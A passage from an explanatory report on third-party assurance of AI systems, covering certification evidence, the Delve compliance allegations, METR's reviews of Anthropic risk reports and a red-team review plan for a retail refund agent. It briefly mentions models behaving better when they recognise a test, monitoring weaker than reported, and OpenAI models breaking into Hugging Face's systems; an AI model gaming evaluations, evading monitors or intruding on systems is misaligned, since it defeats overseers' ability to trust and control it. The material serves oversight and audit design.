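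AIUC-1 is the only assessment available to the retailer that requires tests of how the agent itself behaves, so it is the most likely to yield a failure rate. The retailer should ask how many test conversations the assessors ran and how they chose them. If the assessors ran 1,000 ordinary conversations and saw no harmful action, the failure rate could still be 30 times the limit.

### Whether certified organisations do better

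Nobody seems to have measured whether organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 cause less harm than others. There is evidence on older standards, but it is mixed.

Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel studied OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety management standard, in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024). They combined records from large certification companies with injury data that American workplaces had reported to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to get certified. Certification also reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%, judging by similar workplaces that never got certified.

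The study separates two effects that a simple comparison would mix up. Suppose certified workplaces have 3 injuries a year per 100 workers and uncertified ones have 5. Certification may have made the workplaces safer, or safer workplaces may be more likely to get certified. To find out, researchers can match each certified workplace with an uncertified one that had the same injury rate beforehand, say 4 per 100 workers. If the certified group's rate then falls to 3.2 while the other group's stays at 4, a difference in earlier injury rates can't explain the 20% drop.

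Matching doesn't completely rule out other explanations. A company might hire a keen new safety manager who gets it certified and fixes the machinery, but who would have fixed the machinery without certification. Employers also report the injury figures themselves, and certification may change how carefully they record injuries.

Random selection avoids the bias that arises when keen managers volunteer their workplaces. California's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. They found that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. This is good evidence that visits from outsiders can make workplaces safer.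 But the inspectors could impose fines and the workplaces hadn't hired them, so the result may not apply to certification bodies.

The evidence on the other side comes from seals that websites display to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared which sites held such seals with the results of automated safety tests for problems such as spam and unwanted software. Of the sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of all tested sites, so a visitor who preferred sites with the seal would have been more likely to choose an untrustworthy one than a visitor who ignored it.

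Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. Dubious sites gain much more from a seal than sites people already trust, and TRUSTe did little to keep the dubious ones out. Sites certified by the Better Business Bureau, which checked applicants more strictly, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

Whether a certificate is a good sign can depend on how strict the assessor is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all agent vendors are careful, and that 30% of the careful ones and 60% of the careless ones apply for a certificate. If every applicant gets one, only 33% of certified vendors are careful, compared with 50% of all vendors, so the certificate is a bad sign. If the assessor instead passes every careful vendor but only one in ten careless vendors from the same group of applicants, 83% of certified vendors are careful.

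A retailer choosing between vendors doesn't need to know whether certification made a vendor careful (improvement) or identified one that already was (selection). A retailer deciding whether to get certified itself should care only about improvement, because selection wouldn't change its own practices.

If 200 companies applied to an AI certifier at once, each with one agent, it could test all the agents, randomly choose 100 to certify first, and test all 200 again before starting on the rest. Comparing the first results with tests of agents whose makers hadn't applied would show how applicants' agents already differed from others. Comparing the certified and uncertified agents in the second round would show what certification changes. Both measurements would be fairly cheap. Harmful actions would probably be too rare to count, but the certifier could count near misses instead.

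### The Delve affair

All of this assumes that somebody carried out the assessment. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies get SOC 2 reports and similar documents, of selling "fake compliance" (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer, who identified as an employee of a former client, worked with people from other clients. They had learned that a spreadsheet linking to hundreds of Delve clients' audit reports was publicly accessible.

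The main allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, and that the audit firms signed them without doing independent work. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), 493 of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical text, with the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusions were identical in all 259 Type 2 reports, including a sentence with a missing word. The accuser also alleged that some conclusions were written before the period they were supposed to cover had ended.

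DeepDelver describes this from a client's side. Delve allegedly supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and a public "trust page" listing security measures before the client had done any work. The price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during the sales talks, with another certification and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the full $6,000 went to the penetration test, that would be $30 an hour. DeepDelver also admits that the client adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. This admission makes the account somewhat more believable, since it doesn't flatter DeepDelver.

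Delve denies the allegations. It told customers and reporters that it doesn't issue audit reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions in them, and that the allegedly fake evidence was only templates. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) quotes the founders calling the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". They said the posts mixed fabricated claims with screenshots and data taken out of context. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways".

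Shared wording alone is weak evidence of fraud, because accountants follow standard forms for their reports and a typing error in a template will appear in every document made from it. Identical facts are harder to explain. Wemoral's post *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* identifies the faulty sentence as one stating that there had been no security incidents. Wemoral sells whistleblowing software, and its post treats the allegations as true. If each company had just a 2% chance of an incident during its period, the chance that all 259 had none would be about 1 in 190. But small start-ups may rarely notice incidents, or the auditors may have repeated what clients told them, which would be poor auditing but not necessarily fabrication.

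People whose data leaked from Mercor, a company that recruits workers to train AI, have sued over the breach. One of the suits also names Delve because it had certified a software supplier, Berrie AI, according to a Business Insider article on ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a notice from a law firm with its own case against Mercor, links the breach to a weakness involving LiteLLM, an open-source program that Berrie AI makes. The suit naming Delve establishes only what the plaintiff claims, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether the allegations are true.

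In May 2026, the AICPA alerted its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work, to the general problem without naming Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that if a firm gives different clients identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, its work is "nonconforming", meaning that it breaks professional standards. The alert warns that reviewing one SOC 2 file is often not enough, and reviewers who see warning signs may compare about five. The profession hasn't published a finding that Delve's auditors violated these standards. Pearlman, in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, reports that the AICPA has promised to act against any members found at fault.

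Peer reviews are also infrequent. Firms in the AICPA's programme have one every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025), and Pearlman notes that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. A new firm that issued 30 reports a month could issue 540 before its first review, while truthfully telling customers that it was enrolled in peer review.

A buyer is in a worse position than a peer reviewer because a buyer normally sees only one report, and a copied report can look fine on its own. The buyer can still ask for evidence that a template wouldn't contain. IANS suggests that companies pick 5 to 10 of their published controls at random and check that current evidence exists. The retailer could do the same with its vendor. If the report describes quarterly reviews of who has access to customer data, the vendor should be able to produce the dated record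 of the last review, with the name of someone who lost access because of it.

### What certification is good for

Without certificates, most buyers usually wouldn't inspect a vendor carefully themselves. A vendor with 500 business customers can't let each of them interview its engineers, and a small retailer has no power to insist. One competent assessment can serve all 500. It also sets a common minimum, so a vendor can't undercut competitors by skipping routine work such as cancelling old passwords. Preparing for the assessment may be worth as much as the result, because staff tend to fix problems when they know an outsider will ask about them.

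Certification also continues after launch. A self-assessment can go unreviewed for years, but a certified company must let auditors return on a schedule or lose its certificate.

An accountant who signs a false opinion risks losing their licence, and a company that misrepresents its certification may face regulators and angry customers, but these consequences can be slow and small. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 for each recheck it allegedly skipped.

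An outside assessment of the refund agent is most useful when the retailer directs it at a specific claim in the assurance case. One such claim is that only tested releases reach customers, which an accountant preparing a Type 2 report could examine directly. Suppose the retailer made 50 releases last year, and the accountant picks 25 at random and finds a test record from before launch for each. If five or more of the 50 had gone out untested, the chance of missing them all would be under 3%, so there were probably no more than four. But a single untested release caused the seven wrongful refunds, and 50 releases are few enough that the retailer should pay for the extra day and have the accountant check them all.

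## Independent review of the developer's evidence

An accountant can check all 50 releases and tell the retailer that staff tested each one before launch. An independent reviewer judges whether those tests support the safety claim.

Suppose the retailer's case for release 3.2 cites 30,000 clean test conversations. A certification assessor would look for a testing procedure and records showing that staff followed it, and would find both. A reviewer who opened the test files would see 300 scenarios, each run 100 times. Because of this repetition, the 30,000 conversations may be worth only about 2,750 independent tests, far too few to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. The reviewer would therefore reject the argument, even though everything the retailer wrote is true.

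METR rejected one of Anthropic's arguments in much the same way. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." That doesn't mean the risk was high, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. By May, METR (2026) had written an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match it.

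### What a good review needs

Reviewers can judge only the evidence they see. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Preparing evidence for reviewers can also uncover problems before they read it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the fourth of its break-ins while gathering transcripts for METR.

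The reviewers also have to understand the evidence they examine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that technical evaluators know how models behave and how people attack them, while auditors know how to examine controls and evidence, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in auditors getting some of the work. The refund agent's reviewers should also include someone who knows how refund fraud works.

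If the retailer chooses the scope, it can get a favourable report without hiding anything. A review of payments alone would leave out theft by people who sign in with stolen passwords, the biggest open problem in the case. It is better to let the reviewers decide where to look and have them state at the top of their report anything the retailer put off limits.

Reviewers' freedom to publish matters because a company that can suppress a bad review can try again with another reviewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all safety claims are sound, and that reviewers approve every sound claim and 20% of unsound ones. A claim that one reviewer has approved is then 83% likely to be sound. But if companies may hire three reviewers and publish only the best result, an unsound claim has a 49% chance of getting at least one approval. A claim with a published approval is then only 67% likely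 to be sound, and readers never learn about the other two reviews.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the faults assessors find before the assessors publish them. That is reasonable for many faults. If a reviewer had published the courier route while it was still open, anyone with a tracking number could have used it. But the contract needs a deadline, such as 30 days, because otherwise a company can delay publication indefinitely.

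Somebody then has to act on the findings. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that reviews inside AI companies may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. The retailer can commit in advance that, if the reviewers report a serious fault, the payment system will cut the agent's refund limit to zero until they agree that the retailer has fixed the fault.

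### What happened when auditors stopped working for the polluters

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required its more polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

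- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool
- engineers returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

Among the other plants, which carried on as before, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups were more truthful under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from using more honest people.

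The plants also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. This makes sense because the regulator tended to reserve its heaviest penalties for extreme violators, and truthful reports showed which plants those were.

The four changes were made together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It does show that auditors respond to who hires them and to the chance that somebody will check their work. There is no obvious reason AI auditors would be different, and several of the fixes are easy to copy. A trade association could collect fees from 50 retailers and assign reviewers at random. A retailer acting alone could pay a second reviewer to repeat a random tenth of the first one's checks. If the first reviewer invented the results of 20 checks, there would be an 88% chance that the second would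 repeat at least one of them.

But the Gujarat auditors were measuring emissions, which an engineer could measure again and compare with a legal limit. The retailer's database tests and drill times can also be repeated and checked. No instrument exists for checking the claim that "severe misalignment is very unlikely", and two honest experts can read the same transcripts and disagree. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Better incentives would make reviewers of such claims more honest, but wouldn't give them a way to check the claims. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish the plants, whereas reviewers of AI companies often have no such body to report to.

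### Two reviews of the same risk report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on very different terms. (The report also contains a review by Claude, listed in its contents by Anthropic. That may catch mistakes, but Claude is hardly independent when its own alignment is in question.)

The October review covered the misalignment section, which contains eight claims. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".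 After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A verdict that the risk is low may also hold for the next model if the safeguards are what keep it low. But if the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to do much harm, every more capable model puts the verdict in doubt.

The November review covered the section on automated research and development. It was part of a much larger project in which the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes, however,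 that they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR could see but outsiders couldn't, put more emphasis on the uncertainty, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

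Alongside this review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its own study of how fast Anthropic is progressing. In it, METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe which important evidence it couldn't discuss. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. Readers can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most useful for choosing a number within that range.

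| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment | Automated research and development |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal version of its report | A private version of the report, internal data and interviews |
| Anthropic's control over publication | It could veto or redact the review, and did neither | It could redact anything non-public, and removed most of the key evidence from the companion study |
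| Verdict | Low risk, mainly because of limited capabilities | Low risk, but the warning threshold may have been crossed |
| What a reader still has to trust | Anthropic's account of the facts | METR's interpretation of evidence the public can't see |

A review based only on the developer's report is more convincing when it goes against the developer. If an argument falls short even on the facts the developer selected, reviewers don't need more access to reject it. So an outside reader can be fairly confident that Anthropic's report didn't rule out misalignment. The October review gives much weaker support for the claim that the risk was low, because the reviewers couldn't find out what Anthropic had missed or left out.

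With deep access, METR could compare Anthropic's statements with Anthropic's data, so its agreement in November should count for more. But readers who rely on that agreement have to trust METR's competence and independence. Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. That is a good reason for secrecy, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could be dangerous. It could also be an excuse to remove something embarrassing, and the public can't tell which passages were removed for which reason. A second group of reviewers could examine the redacted evidence and report whether they agree with METR, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements.

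### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to the company, too small and too easy to remove to be a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR has a staff of about 35, while Anthropic has thousands. Because Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, Gyges rejects Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's comparison of METR's role to that of government supervisors working inside banks.

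METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

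METR's published findings are some evidence against the charge that it can't be critical of Anthropic. It has said publicly that one Anthropic report didn't support its conclusion, that another was far from adequate, and that Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold. However, METR also agreed in both reviews of the August report that the risk was low, and a reviewer too close to Anthropic might have made the same criticisms and reached the same verdict.

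Shared beliefs may be a bigger problem than money. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI. People who learned to think about AI risk in the same circles as the developers may overlook the same dangers, even if nobody pays them. Adding reviewers with different backgrounds helps. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models broke into in July.

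Although METR can embarrass Anthropic, Gyges is right that it has no power to stop the company from training or releasing a model. METR is a useful source of information about Anthropic, but calling it a regulator would be misleading.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) offers a partial answer, though it was not written as a reply to Gyges. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" or "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could test, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the models to do well on them. She therefore wants the evidence to be public. Readers would then depend much less on METR's judgement, and METR's friendships would matter less. The redactions in November show that Anthropic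 is far from allowing this.

METR made its own proposal for alignment assessments in October 2026. It presented the proposal as a way of "better informing the public about loss-of-control risks", whereas a certifier mainly issues passes. Apollo Research would organise reviews around developers' specific safety claims. Evaluators would try to verify or falsify each claim and report publicly. Cotra's objection applies to this plan for now. Anthropic's claims include phrases such as "somewhat likely", and a reviewer can show that the argument for such a claim is weak but can hardly prove the claim false. The plan suits the refund agent much better, because the retailer's claim includes a number.

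Other developers are trying similar arrangements. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

### The rules for outside reviewers

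In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, several large AI companies pledged to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. A committee of independent board members is supposed to oversee the findings and the company's response. But Desai points out that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep the pledge either by giving a critical team months of access or by paying a friendly consultant for a week.

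American states have started to fill the gap. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the laws that they passed in 2026:

| State | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access, keeping records and publishing results |
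| California | SB 813 | Asks a state agency to bring people together to write standards for outside reviewers |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit |
| Virginia | HB 797 | Orders a study of how the state could license auditors |

Only the Illinois law requires an audit. The others cover who may conduct one and how, and much of the detail is still to come. A retailer in California should check whether the register covers the kind of review it wants before hiring a reviewer.

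Britain has preferred to encourage a market in AI assurance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the field, worth about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, and suggested that this could grow to £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI were reduced. Outside assessors are a relatively small part of that market. The roadmap's plans included a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession, but it dates from the previous government, and the current one may not carry them out.

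Neither a growing market for reviews nor a legal duty to buy one guarantees that the reviews will be good. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American campaign group, lists eight factors that outside assessment needs in order to work. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's law on hiring tools, which it considers too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* adds that it is still very hard to design AI tests that measure what the assessors want to measure, a problem that no rule about independence can solve.

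A law could easily go wrong in the ways CDT describes. For the refund agent, a rule requiring an annual audit of "unauthorised payments" would protect the retailer's money but not the woman hiding from a former partner or the customers whose refunds the agent wrongly refuses.

### What a deployer can obtain

The retailer can't send a team to Anthropic or OpenAI for eleven weeks, but it can read the developer's public reports and METR's reviews of them. These documents are about catastrophes and have little bearing on whether an agent will refund a customer whose kettle never arrived. They are more useful for judging how candid the developer is. A company that publishes an outside review calling its report inadequate is probably more likely to admit a fault that affects its customers.

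The retailer has some bargaining power before it signs a contract and should use it. It can ask the vendor for full test reports under a confidentiality agreement, advance notice of any change to the model, prompt notice of incidents, and permission for outsiders to attack a copy of the agent. A small retailer may get only some of these. The retailer then records whatever the vendor refuses as an assumption in the assurance case, so reviewers can see how much depends on it.

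The retailer has a big advantage over the developers, however, because it can give its reviewers nearly everything that matters on the first morning, including the agent's instructions, the database rule, the payment system, the test files and the logs. None of this would help a rival build a better model, so the retailer has much less reason to redact it. It should remove customers' names from the logs before the reviewers see them, and leave some details of the fraud checks out of the published summary.

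### A proportionate review of the refund agent

Two reviewers could do a useful job in ten working days between them. One should be good at attacking software, and the other should know retail fraud. The board, not the manager of the refund agent project, should hire them and pay a fixed fee whatever they find. They should have no other business with the retailer.

| Work | Days | What would make them reject part of the case |
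|---|---|---|
| Read the claim and the list of open defeaters | ½ | The claim leaves out a harm that customers would expect it to cover |
| Call the agent's tools directly and ask for other customers' data | 2 | Any tool returns it |
| Examine the test conversations and the grader | 1½ | The tests repeat a few scenarios, or the grader misses planted failures |
| Attack the agent through the chat window | 3 | They obtain forbidden refunds in ways that the retailer hadn't found |
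| Plant failures in the live system, including one on a Saturday night | 1 | Nobody responds, or the response takes hours |
| Compare the release that customers use with the one that the retailer tested | 1 | The two differ |
| Write the report | 1 | |

The reviewers won't have time to read 30,000 transcripts, and reading a random sample would turn up almost no failures. They can instead write 60 harmful transcripts and mix them into the grader's queue. If the grader catches all 60, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of similar failures. They can leave out the model's training and objectives, because the retailer claims nothing about them. They can also leave out most of the policy documents, which an assessor for a certificate would read.

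The retailer can also test the reviewers. Before they arrive, an engineer reopens the courier route in the copy of the system they will attack and tells only the board. If the reviewers don't find it in two days of calling the tools directly, they might also have missed a fault that nobody planted, so the retailer should rely less on the rest of their report.

If the reviewers did this work on the current case, they could accept that the database returns only the signed-in customer's orders, and that the agent can't reveal where customers live because it never receives their addresses. But they would have to reject the claim that the agent discloses another customer's data in fewer than 2 in 100,000 conversations, because the retailer still doesn't know how many accounts thieves control, and a thief who signs in with a stolen password can ask the agent what the victim has bought. The overall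 claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000 depends on that one, so the reviewers couldn't approve it either. The retailer would need to estimate how often thieves use its customers' accounts, or make the agent ask for a second proof of identity before it discusses past orders.
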